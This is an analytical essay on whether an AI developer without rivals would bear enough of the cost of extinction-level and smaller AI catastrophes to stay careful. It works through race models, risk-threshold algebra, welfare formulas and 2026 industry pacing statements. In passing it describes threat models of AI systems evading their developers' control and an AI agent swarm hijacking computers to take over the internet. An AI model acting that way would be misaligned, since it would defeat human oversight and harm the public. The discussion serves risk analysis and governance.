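# Extinction-level and sub-extinction AI catastrophes: how much of the risk a sole developer bears

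## Two kinds of catastrophe and two meanings of bearing the cost

Research on catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) covers disasters of very different sizes, and the size affects who suffers. Suppose a company loses control of an AI system it trained, and the system kills every human being, including the company's directors. Suppose instead that the system disables the banks, ports and power grids of a region on another continent. Millions of people there lose their savings and their work, and some die in hospitals without electricity, while the company settles a few claims and keeps selling its product.

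In both cases the directors risked other people's lives, but only the disaster that killed everyone put their own at risk. Some writers on AI governance argue from this difference that a developer with no rivals would be careful about AI that could kill everyone, since nobody would be hurrying it and its own leaders would be among the dead. It is much less clear whether the same self-interest would protect the distant region. The question is therefore how much risk of each kind such a developer would accept, compared with developers who compete and with someone who counted everyone's losses.

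### From fifty deaths to everyone

An extinction-level catastrophe kills all or nearly all people, including those who decided to take the risk. A sub-extinction catastrophe is a very large disaster, perhaps regional or mainly economic, that most people survive, usually including the developer's leaders.

Economists have their own reason for treating extinction separately. A lecture on the subject, the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), starts from a standard formula for the welfare of a society over time:

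W = E ∫₀^∞ e^(−ρt) · u(c_t) · S_t dt

Here c_t is consumption at time t, u(c_t) is the wellbeing people get from it, ρ is the discount rate, and E is the average over uncertain outcomes. S_t is 1 while humanity survives and 0 afterwards. In an ordinary disaster, consumption falls, sometimes severely, and later recovers, while S_t stays at 1. Extinction sets S_t to 0 permanently, so the sum includes no wellbeing after that point.

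The lecture places a collapse from which humanity never recovers in the same category as extinction. That makes sense for valuing the future, but not for predicting what a developer will do. A permanent collapse could destroy nearly as much future value as extinction would, yet do little harm to the developer's leaders if it left them in comfort for the rest of their lives. Their incentives depend on whether they could expect to be among the dead. Asking this also helps with intermediate cases, such as a pandemic that kills two people in three.

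Expert surveys tend to group extinction with catastrophes that people could survive. The lecture cites one in which Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording. Disempowerment may leave a developer's leaders alive, so we can't tell from the figure how much of the danger they would personally share.

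Many past catastrophes fell short of extinction. The Black Death killed around one in three Europeans, the 1918 influenza killed tens of millions of people, and COVID-19 killed millions and cost trillions of dollars. There is no natural minimum for what counts as a catastrophe, but lawmakers have had to set one.

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. The statute, which the online archive AGORA reproduces in *California SB 53* (2025), defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's most powerful models will materially contribute to either of two outcomes:

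- the death or serious injury of more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property

The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded the control of its developer or user, or carried out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

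The same two figures appear in New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the New York State Legislature. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final wording on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The version she signed in December 2025 set the threshold at 100 deaths or $1 billion, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An analysis by the California State Assembly shows that an earlier draft of the California bill also had 100 people where the final text has 50, and neither number follows from the nature of AI.

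Companies have adopted the legal threshold too, at least for legal purposes. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 partly to meet California's requirements, covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 fatalities, or to $1 billion of property damage or losses, in a single incident. Unlike the statute, this wording omits serious injuries. OpenAI also keeps an older document, the Preparedness Framework, for what it regards as the most serious risks, and warns that the two may define catastrophic risk differently. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the older document was being rewritten.

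Fifty deaths is a low threshold for a "catastrophe", since many airliners carry more people than that. Killing all eight billion people now alive would mean about 160 million times as many deaths, and the laws treat every death toll in that range alike.

The California and New York definitions also leave out some large disasters. Because they require a single incident, they exclude damage that builds up slowly. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The systemic risks, which include effects on the labor market and on human autonomy, have no obvious place in either state's definition. New York also does not count a fall in share prices as property damage. A regional slump of lost wages and falling share prices might therefore not meet either definition, no matter how many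 people it ruined.

These thresholds would also largely not cover a sole developer that was a government project. Both states exclude risks from lawful activity of the federal government, and New York's definition of a "person" who can be a frontier developer covers only nongovernmental bodies.

The definitions determine what a developer must assess, publish and report, not who must pay for the harm if a threshold is crossed. New York can fine developers up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, for failures such as not filing an incident report or breaching their own safety framework. The act gives victims no new right to sue but leaves their rights under other laws unchanged.

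### Whose losses count

Economists call a cost an externality when it falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it. Factory smoke is the textbook case. With AI, outsiders bear part of the risk but have no say in what the developer does.

The Australian Treasury lecture expresses the resulting problem as MSB(M) > MPB(M), where M is the effort put into reducing risk. This means that a little more effort benefits society more than it benefits whoever pays for it, so people who pay for safety themselves will buy too little.

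Several things cause that gap, and only some of them depend on competition. Each country has reason to hope that another will pay for safety, because every country benefits no matter which one pays. Safety research helps a company's competitors as well as the company that funds it, so it is a poor way to get ahead. A developer that no longer had to worry about rivals would feel less of both pressures. But people who are not yet born cannot vote, bargain or sue, however many AI developers there are.

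A sole developer is a company, a state or a joint project that builds frontier AI with no rival close enough to affect its choices. Nobody holds that position in late 2026, but the idea is still useful because it shows what a developer would do if no rival pushed it to hurry. Theorists study the pressure to hurry with race models, which describe mathematically how developers trade safety for a better chance of finishing first.

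Both need a standard for comparison. The usual one is the planner's benchmark, which is the level of risk an imaginary planner would choose after counting everyone's gains and losses. That level need not be zero, since AI that cures diseases may be worth some danger to the people it would cure.

The strictness of the benchmark depends partly on whether the planner counts future people, though it can be strict even without them. The Treasury lecture reports a model by the economist Charles Jones in which society should spend more than 8 percent of its income each year on reducing existential risk from AI, even if people care only about themselves. It also reports a model by Growiec and Prettner that weighs explosive growth against a chance of extinction. In some versions, a person representing the whole population would prefer not to develop transformative AI at all.

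### Deterrence and equal shares

People internalize a cost when they bear it themselves, so that it counts in their own decisions. People arguing about AI use "internalize" in two senses and shift from one to the other.

A developer internalizes a catastrophe in the deterrence sense if its own loss would be large enough to stop it from going ahead. It does so in the equal-shares sense if its loss share, the fraction of the catastrophe's total loss that falls on it, equals its gain share, the fraction of AI's total benefit that it keeps.

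A hypothetical project shows how much a developer's share of the gain can differ from its share of the loss. If the project succeeds, the world gains $1 trillion and the developer keeps $100 billion of it, a gain share of 10 percent. If it ends in catastrophe, nobody gains anything and the world loses $100 trillion. The developer and its leaders bear $1 trillion of that loss, a loss share of 1 percent.

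The losses include lives, which economists usually value by what people will pay to avoid small risks of death. Someone who would pay $10,000 to avoid a 1-in-1,000 chance of death implies a value of $10 million per life. This method is unreliable when the chance of death is large, so the figures only illustrate the arithmetic.

| Chance of catastrophe | Developer's expected result | Developer's choice | World's expected result | Planner's choice |
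|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −$120 billion | Stop | −$19.2 trillion | Stop |
| 5% | +$45 billion | Go ahead | −$4.05 trillion | Stop |
| 0.5% | +$94.5 billion | Go ahead | +$0.495 trillion | Go ahead |

At a 20 percent chance of catastrophe, deterrence works. The developer stands to lose ten times what it could gain, so it stops for purely selfish reasons. Equal shares still fails, because the developer takes 10 percent of the gain but only 1 percent of the loss. That failure does no harm at 20 percent, where the planner would also stop, but at 5 percent the developer goes ahead with a project that costs the world $4 trillion on average.

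The general rule takes a line of algebra. Let p be the chance of catastrophe, B the total benefit, C the total cost, γ the gain share and λ the loss share. The developer goes ahead as long as (1 − p)γB is greater than pλC. It therefore stops at

p* = γB / (γB + λC)

which is its private risk threshold, the highest probability of catastrophe at which going ahead still looks worthwhile to it. In the example p* is about 9 percent. The planner counts the whole gain and the whole loss, so both shares equal 1 and the threshold is B / (B + C), or about 1 percent. The two thresholds coincide exactly when γ = λ. Stated as odds, the developer's limit is the planner's limit multiplied by γ/λ, here a factor of ten.

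The developer's loss share therefore means little without its gain share. Raising the loss share to 10 percent or cutting the gain share to 1 percent would lower the developer's threshold to the planner's. A developer whose loss share exceeded its gain share would be too cautious by the planner's standard and would turn down projects that were good for the world as a whole. Equal shares would not remove all risk, because the planner in the example accepts any risk under about 1 percent.

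Deterrence always depends on probability, so the claim that fear of death will restrain a developer is incomplete unless it includes how likely the catastrophe must be before the developer holds back. Companies seldom give that number. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* commits the company to weighing the scale and probability of harm against the strength of its safeguards before accepting a risk, but does not specify a percentage at which the company would refuse.

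The world's loss could still be $100 trillion but fall almost entirely on a distant region, so that the developer bears only $10 billion. The developer's threshold then rises to about 91 percent, and it would go ahead at odds that would horrify the people living there. It no longer internalizes the loss in either sense.

This very simple model lets the developer only go ahead or stop, whereas a real developer can also slow down or spend more on safety. It also treats the developer as one person who cares only about expected dollars. It still helps interpret claims about who bears the cost of AI. The Australian Treasury lecture's claim that firms and states capture much of the upside and "bear only a fraction of the downside" is about whether their shares of the two are equal. Developers might be deterred even if the claim is true, because a small fraction of an enormous loss can still be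 more than a developer is willing to risk. Similarly, the remark that a developer's leaders would die along with everyone else may be a good reason to expect deterrence, but not equal shares.

Three positions follow from these distinctions:

- A sole developer would be careful about extinction because its own leaders would die too, a view that fits the race model of Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman.
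- Even extinction is mostly a cost to other people, so a sole developer would accept more risk of it than the planner would.
- Whatever it does about extinction, a sole developer would neglect catastrophes that fall on outsiders, all the more because the law can never make it pay more than it owns.

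## The view that shared death restrains a developer without rivals

A developer whose AI kills everyone gains nothing from finishing first, because its directors and customers die too, and a government that funded the project has no country left to govern. A developer that understood this would need a strong reason to hurry, and the reason usually given is that a rival might finish first. If the rival projects merged, that reason would disappear, and the combined developer could test its system for as long as it liked before switching it on.

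Biological weapons offer a loose parallel, because they can infect the army that uses them. *Information Hazards in AI Races*, a paper on competition to develop dangerous technologies, mentions this as one proposed reason why countries have rarely used them, even though the treaty against them is weak. But biological weapons are also slow and hard to aim, so armies have other reasons not to use them.

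Theorists build this argument into the payoffs of their models more often than they defend it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, came close to stating it in September 2026, when he wrote that racing at all costs "seems absurd once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes" (quoted in Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*). He seems to have meant "internalizes" in the everyday sense of taking something in, but the economic sense of bearing the consequences oneself also applies, because the stakes include his own life.

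Other writers imply the argument when they explain the effects of rivalry. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a collective action problem in which every company invests less in safety than it would prefer, and none improves its position relative to the others. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. Both accounts suggest that the same people would be more careful without a rival, though neither shows that they would be careful enough.

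Rivalry can also make safety tests less useful. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper on the race to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can), compares what AI systems can do with what safety techniques can handle. When tests show that the next system will exceed what those techniques can handle, somebody has to hold it back. A sole developer could shelve the system for a year, but a developer with a competitor two months behind would lose its lead by doing so and may release the system anyway.

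### How the 2013 race model works

The best-known formal version of the argument comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, a short technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. They imagine n teams competing to build the first powerful AI, under these rules:

- Each team has a capability c, its skill at building AI. Chance sets it anywhere between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely.
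- Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
- The team with the highest score, c − s, wins the race and builds its AI.
- The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- If the AI works, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − e. If there is a disaster, every team gets 0.

The letter e stands for enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. The parameter μ determines how much skill matters. When μ is large, teams differ widely in skill and a team gains little by skimping on safety, but when it is small, a little recklessness can decide the race.

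In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the situation in 2013, when research groups knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Since nothing distinguishes the teams, they all choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n.

To find that s, suppose one team considers cutting its safety by a tiny amount ε. The cut turns a narrow defeat into a victory whenever the team would have lost by less than ε, which happens with probability of about ε/μ. Winning is worth s to the team, because the AI works with probability s and then pays 1. Letting a rival win is worth s(1 − e). The difference is se, so the expected benefit of the cut is

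ε · se/μ

The cut also has a cost. With probability 1/n the team would have won anyway, and it now runs an extra risk ε of losing everything. The expected cost is

ε · 1/n

Teams stop cutting when the two are equal. Setting se/μ = 1/n gives

s = μ/(en)

and a disaster risk of 1 − μ/(en). If μ is at least as large as en, cutting safety never pays and every team chooses s = 1.

With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams produce a 50 percent risk of disaster and five teams produce 80 percent. In the two-team race, each team wins half the time and the winner's AI avoids disaster half the time, so each team's expected payoff is 0.25, compared with 0.5 if both had chosen total safety. With five teams, each team's expected payoff is 0.04, compared with 0.2 if all had chosen total safety. Each team would gladly sign an agreement to be careful if it could trust the others to keep it.

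Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know more. Their formulas give these risks when μ and e are both 1:

| Number of teams | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Knowledge of capabilities raises the risk because teams can use it to judge when taking risks is worthwhile. A team that knows it is weak has little chance of winning unless it takes risks. When every team's capability is public, the leader can take only as many precautions as its lead over the runner-up allows.

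The report's main advice about the number of competitors is to encourage groups to merge. But if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, more teams can mean less risk, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others. When μ is 5 and e is 0.5, the formula gives a risk of 3 percent for two teams and 1.3 percent for five.

### What happens with one team

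Armstrong and colleagues recommend that teams merge but do not analyze the case in which only one team is left. Their formula cannot be used to settle that case, because the benefit of cutting safety in the formula comes from overtaking a rival, which a lone team does not have.

The formula, like those for better-informed teams, applies only to two or more teams. Setting n = 1 happens to give the correct result, s = 1, when μ and e are both 1, but it gives an incorrect s = 0.5 when μ is 0.5. The formulas for better-informed teams would incorrectly give a lone team a 50 percent risk even when μ and e are both 1.

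A single team always wins, so its payoff is 1 with probability s and 0 with probability 1 − s. Its expected payoff is s, which is highest at s = 1. Merging the last two teams therefore reduces the risk from 50 percent to zero, even if the merged team cares only about itself.

That zero follows from the model's assumptions that the winner loses everything in a disaster and that the only drawback of safety is falling behind in the race. A lone team has no rivals to fall behind, so it gives up nothing by being safe.

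If we assume that safety requires no sacrifice, the size of the lone team's own loss in a disaster hardly matters. Even if a disaster left it with 90 percent of the prize, the team would still choose total safety, because it would give up nothing to save the remaining 10 percent. The size of its loss starts to matter once it has to give something up for safety.

Suppose that the team must give up a tenth of the prize for total safety and proportionately less for partial safety, so that each percentage point of safety takes 0.1 percent of the prize. If the team would lose the whole prize in a disaster, each percentage point saves it 1 percent of the prize on average, and it chooses as much safety as it can. If it would lose only a twentieth of the prize, each percentage point saves it 0.05 percent, which is less than it gives up. The team then chooses no safety, and in this model that makes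 a disaster certain.

Extinction fits the assumption of total loss about as well as anything could, since nobody in the project would survive to enjoy any of the prize. The assumption that safety requires no sacrifice is much harder to defend. Some precautions take little effort, such as testing a model before selling it, but removing the last doubts about a system that nobody fully understands might take years. A lone team would stop when the sacrifice needed for more safety outweighed the benefit, and accept the remaining risk. It might also be unable to remove all the risk, whatever it sacrificed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, writes that risks can never be brought to precisely zero.

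Waiting carries risks even for people who fear death. In an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that he himself survived a cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that he feels the urgency personally. A leader who thinks this way might be killed by AI or, if AI is delayed, by a disease it could have cured, and he would face both risks even without competitors.

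The one-team result therefore supports a weaker claim than zero risk. A developer without rivals has one less reason to cut safety, and if its leaders would die in the disaster, they have a strong reason to make the AI much safer. How much safer they would make it depends on what they would have to give up to do so, which the 2013 model leaves out. The model also leaves out the option of not building the AI.

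### When safety uses up resources

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a newer model, in which firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. Investing in speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while investing in safety delays AGI but lowers the chance of "doom", the paper's word for an existential catastrophe.

They then consider fragmentation, in which the same total resources are spread over more firms. The industry shifts resources from safety to speed, AGI arrives sooner, and doom is more likely when it does. As in the 2013 model, competition raises the risk, but this result doesn't assume that safety is free.

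They also find that a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI when the market is below a critical size and to lose when it is above that size, yet firms race even in the larger markets.

An invented example shows how sensible people could end up in such a race. Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it, every firm loses 500 if doom follows, and the probability of doom is 25 percent whoever builds it. Building AGI then has an expected value of 75 − 125 = −50, so a sole developer would stay out and get 0. But if a rival is going to build AGI regardless, a firm that stays out still bears its share of the risk and expects −125. If it races with an even chance of winning, it expects −125 + 37.5 = −87.5, which is still terrible but better than staying out.

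Dziuda gives the same explanation in an account of the research published by the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026). She says firms keep racing "Because other firms are racing", and that a catastrophe would affect them whether or not they took part. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) has a related result, in which the shared catastrophe cancels out of the racers' choice.

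This example is the best support for the view. The sole developer fears doom as much as the racing firm does, but only the sole developer can avoid it by staying out. So evidence that today's companies take large risks does not settle what one of them would do without rivals.

Consolidation can improve welfare, but only in some circumstances. Devices that let a firm credibly commit to moving slowly can also help, because its competitors then have less reason to hurry. A cautious public project can help in a similar way. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. Below the critical market size, it can also make AGI safer because some of the resources go to safety, but above that size it increases the risk of doom. A cap on computing power could therefore increase the risk in a market that had already consolidated.

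None of this reduces a lone firm's risk to zero. Safety work still delays AGI, so even a firm without rivals would have a reason to skimp on safety if it wanted AGI soon.

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, also isolate the effect of rivalry, by comparing two competing firms with the same two firms run for their joint profit, roughly as they would be after a merger. Each firm can deploy its AI immediately or test it first and deploy later. Deploying first wins a larger share of the market, but an unsafe system can cause a catastrophe, and the firm bears only part of the harm.

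Suppose testing would reveal any danger, and deploying untested AI loses money on average. Firms that maximized their joint profit would wait for the tests. Competing firms may both deploy immediately because each fears losing the market to the other. In some versions of the model, both would wait if each expected the other to wait.

Competition can also make firms too slow. If tests are unreliable and the two systems are very similar, each firm may prefer to let the other deploy first and see what goes wrong. This free-riding makes sense only if the firm that waits survives the other's mistake. The model lets firms withdraw an unsafe system after one period, so it describes a sub-extinction catastrophe better than extinction.

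Choi and colleagues also work out when a monopolist's incentives match society's. The ratio of the harm that falls on others to the firm's own liability must equal the ratio of consumers' benefit to the firm's profit. This is equivalent to the equal-shares condition, because the two ratios are equal exactly when the firm's share of the losses equals its share of the gains. A merger removes the haste that comes from rivalry, but it does not by itself make those shares equal.

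### What the heads of AI companies say stops them

If rivalry makes developers take risks they would rather avoid, they should want to slow down together and be reluctant to do it alone. Many developers described their position this way in 2026.

In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support international work on ways to deliberately slow automated AI development. According to the statement, each company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally.

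In early September Pachocki published *An Alien Mind* (2026), an essay calling for stronger safeguards and international coordination. He wrote that no laboratory had solved AI alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. In *An Alien Mind: Jakub Pachocki Warns Us* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summarized Pachocki's position as being that OpenAI will hold back further scaling on its own as needed, but cannot solve the problem alone. That week Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rival laboratories, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026).

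On September 12 Amodei published the first of his two essays on pacing. Within nine hours Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all endorsed its direction, as Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported. Amodei's plan has three steps:

1. Companies give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for anyone else.
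2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Amodei notes that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

The only step Anthropic took alone lets outsiders watch its work. A company that limited its speed alone would lose its lead, and the plan includes such limits only by agreement with others. A company would write this kind of plan if rivalry were what kept it from slowing down alone.

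A company that simply wanted to look responsible might do the same. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said a refusal would show that they were after favorable regulation. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public. It was also advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) observed that the leading companies could in theory slow down whenever they liked, but listed profit as an obstacle, along with competition and pressure from the White House.

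The profit motive is a problem for the view that rivalry is to blame, because a monopolist wants profit too. Investors who funded AI on the promise of a $30 trillion market would presumably still want a return if Anthropic were the only company left.

In the UChicago Harris account, Bueno de Mesquita says firms may support common rules out of self-interest, because rules that bind everyone relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. On this reading, executives' calls for such rules are evidence about their companies' incentives, whether or not the executives are sincere.

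Some companies did slow down alone. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for part of September, after a series of safety incidents. On November 30, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed limits on superintelligence in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. The company said then that the pause had done real harm to its competitive position, and the two men argued for shared standards partly so that more cautious companies would not be at a disadvantage. The Chinese news report *Anthropic之后OpenAI也呼吁放缓AI发展* (凤凰网, 2026), which relays these points, adds that Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next leading model by six weeks, and that no safety incident had prompted the delay. Rivalry evidently makes caution harder but does not rule it out. Delays of a few weeks give little idea of what either company would do if caution did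 not set it back against competitors.

It is also unclear how much fear of their own deaths influences these people. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent, in a post that Curi and colleagues quote. He was supporting a colleague, Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned and accused both OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives". Hubinger stayed, and said he believed Anthropic was trying its best. Someone who holds that estimate and keeps working may think that leaving would only let others win the race. He may also think the benefits of AI justify a risk of that size, in which case removing the rivals would make less difference.

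Amodei's September essay illustrates his worries with a disaster that most people survive. A swarm of AI agents uses a network of hijacked computers to take over the internet and does perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He expected the scale of possible damage to grow from there. So while the calls for pacing are good evidence that company leaders feel pushed by their competitors, they are weaker evidence that shared death would restrain those leaders once that pressure stopped.

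### Whether a merged project would stop racing

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024), Hadshar and Davidson question whether merging Western countries' AGI projects into one would end the race. Competition between Western companies would fall, but teams inside the project might race each other, and the project might race China.

A Western project with a close Chinese competitor is not a sole developer, so the objection does not affect the claim about what a sole developer would do. It does weaken the case for merging, because a merger could produce a larger project that is still racing.

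Hadshar and Davidson see effects in both directions. Pooling the West's computing power might lengthen its lead over China, leaving more time to pause when the danger is greatest. But China might respond by centralizing its own effort or trying harder to steal the technology, and the merged project might be slow and bureaucratic. If politicians had justified the merger as a way to beat China, they would also find it harder to stop at the crucial moment.

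Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that the United States could not pause because China would not. Amodei similarly accepts that democracies can slow down only as much as their lead over authoritarian states allows. RAND, a policy research institute, has modeled an AGI race between states and expects incentives to keep favoring acceleration.

As a rough guide, the 2013 formula makes disaster risk depend only on the product of enmity and the number of teams when μ is fixed. With μ at 1, five teams with an enmity of 0.4 face a 50 percent risk. If they merge into two national projects that each regard the other's victory as no better than a disaster, enmity rises to 1 and the risk is still 50 percent. The added hostility cancels the benefit of having three fewer competitors.

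A merger would also end any competition to be safer. Rivals have reasons to examine each other's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible, and customers who can tell the difference may pay for a safer product. Amodei calls this a race to the top. He says that when someone joins Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then take more interest in the practice. He has an obvious interest in believing this, but the mechanism is plausible, and a sole developer would have no rivals to lose recruits to.

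Hadshar and Davidson find it very unclear whether centralizing would be good or bad. They tentatively guess that it would be bad on balance, mainly because it would concentrate power. They don't expect centralizing to reduce the risk of an AI takeover by much, since competition with China would probably intensify and regulation could restrain Western companies without a merger.

Their point about teams inside the project applies even to a developer with no foreign rival. Two groups may compete for computing power, promotion, or credit for making the system work, and each may hide a problem that would let the other go first. But colleagues usually gain something from each other's success, which corresponds to low enmity in the 2013 model. With μ at 1, five internal teams would choose total safety if enmity were 0.2 or less, but would run a 60 percent risk of disaster if it were 0.5. A project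 could reduce that risk by rewarding everyone for the success of the whole and by giving the final decision on release to someone outside the teams.

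## The view that even extinction is mostly a cost to other people

If ten directors made the decision that led to human extinction, their own deaths would be about one in every 800 million of the total. They would lose everything they had, and that prospect might be enough to stop them. But eight billion other people would also die, and a purely selfish director would have no reason to take their deaths into account.

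Katja Grace, who led the survey of AI researchers that the Australian Treasury lecture cites, made the argument in AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022). She was responding to the idea that almost nobody would deploy an AI system they knew might destroy humanity. Grace writes that someone could strongly dislike the prospect of extinction and still deploy the system if it would benefit them and they did not value humanity's survival radically more than their other interests. They would be more likely to do so if extinction were uncertain or far off, because the benefits would probably arrive first.

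In one of her examples, a person can hire an AI lawyer for $100 or a human lawyer for $10,000. The person believes that such AI systems are gradually disempowering humanity and doesn't want this to happen, but hires the AI lawyer anyway because one more customer makes so little difference.

Her other example is closer to the case of a sole developer. A person must either deploy the largest model so far or try to call off the project. They think there is a 1 percent chance that this model is the dangerous one, and they value humanity's future less than ten times as much as their career. Avoiding the risk is therefore worth less than a tenth of a career to them. Calling off the project would be a bigger loss to them than that, so they deploy.

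Grace adds that people have even less reason to hold back if they expect others to deploy anyway, but the person in the career example would deploy even without a rival.

Grace concludes that anyone who risks humanity for private gain "will take more risk than is socially optimal", since most of the harm would fall on others. This conclusion depends on the decision-maker gaining something that the others don't. Suppose a ship's passengers must decide whether to sail through a storm to get home a day sooner. Each passenger would lose only their own life if the ship sank, yet a selfish passenger would choose much as the whole ship would, because everyone aboard would also get home sooner. The captain might accept more risk if the shipping line paid a bonus for arriving early.

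### One person's threshold

The private risk threshold can be restated with wellbeing in place of dollars. Let G be the wellbeing a person would gain if the project succeeded, and L the wellbeing they would lose by dying. At a chance of extinction p, going ahead looks worthwhile to them as long as (1 − p)G is greater than pL, so the threshold is

p* = G / (G + L)

Someone who would gain a tenth as much as they would lose has a threshold of 1/11, or about 9 percent. The formula does not include the number of other people who would die.

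To use it, we need to know how much wellbeing money buys. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) values a year of an average American's life at about $250,000, roughly six times the $40,000 it estimates that person consumes in a year. Economists use a number, θ, to describe how fast extra wealth loses value. When θ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. When θ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so wellbeing has an upper limit however rich a person becomes.

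If c is consumption as a multiple of the American average, and death counts as 0, the wellbeing from a year of life is

- 6 + ln c when θ is 1
- 7 − 1/c when θ is 2

Both formulas give 6 for the average American, as they should.

When θ is 1, a citizen who spends $40,000 a year and would spend $80,000 if AI succeeded has a G of ln 2, or 0.69, and an L of 6, so the threshold p* is 0.69/6.69, or about 10 percent. A founder who spends $4 million a year and could spend $4 billion if AI succeeded has a G of ln 1,000, or 6.9, and an L of 6 + ln 100, or 10.6, so p* is about 39 percent. Both calculations assume that extinction would be immediate and that success would not lengthen anyone's life.

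| | θ = 1 | θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Citizen, from $40,000 to $80,000 a year | 10% | 7.7% |
| Founder, from $4 million to $4 billion a year | 39% | 0.14% |

The citizen's threshold hardly depends on θ, but the founder's falls by a factor of nearly 300. When θ is 2, the founder is already so close to the ceiling that another $4 billion a year adds almost nothing, but would still lose a whole life by dying. Jones likewise argues that poor people generally have more to gain from a gamble on much higher living standards, and that the rich should be more reluctant to take it.

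So a founder could receive an enormous share of the money from AI but only a tiny share of the wellbeing. Grace's conclusion depends on the share of wellbeing. When θ is 1, the founder would accept a gamble that the citizens would refuse, as she predicts, but when θ is 2, the founder would refuse gambles that they would accept.

Founders may also want things the table leaves out. Many people who could retire in luxury keep working, presumably because they enjoy power, fame or the work itself. Suppose success would give the founder a place in history worth one unit of wellbeing a year, about a seventh of the founder's current wellbeing. Even with θ at 2, the threshold would rise from 0.14 percent to almost 13 percent. There is no obvious reason to think fame loses its value as quickly as money does.

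### Faster growth and longer lives

Jones works out how much extinction risk would be worth accepting for faster economic growth. In his simplest model, AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent chance of extinction for each year of use. Using AI makes sense until a year of life is worth ten times yearly consumption, because at that point the 1 percent chance of extinction cancels out the 10 percent gain in consumption.

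A year of life is now worth six times yearly consumption, and the multiple rises as people get richer. If θ is 1, it rises so slowly that people should use AI for 40 years, which would make them 55 times richer at a 33 percent total risk of extinction. If θ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they would be 57 percent richer and the total risk would be 4 percent. These results assume a yearly risk of 1 percent. At 2 percent, people should not start using AI at all, for either value of θ. Jones chose both yearly risks purely for illustration.

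In a second model, people face a one-time risk of extinction when they adopt AI. If they survive, either growth rises from 2 to 10 percent a year or consumption immediately becomes infinite. AI may also halve the death rate, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the highest extinction risk worth accepting in each case.

| θ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
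|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

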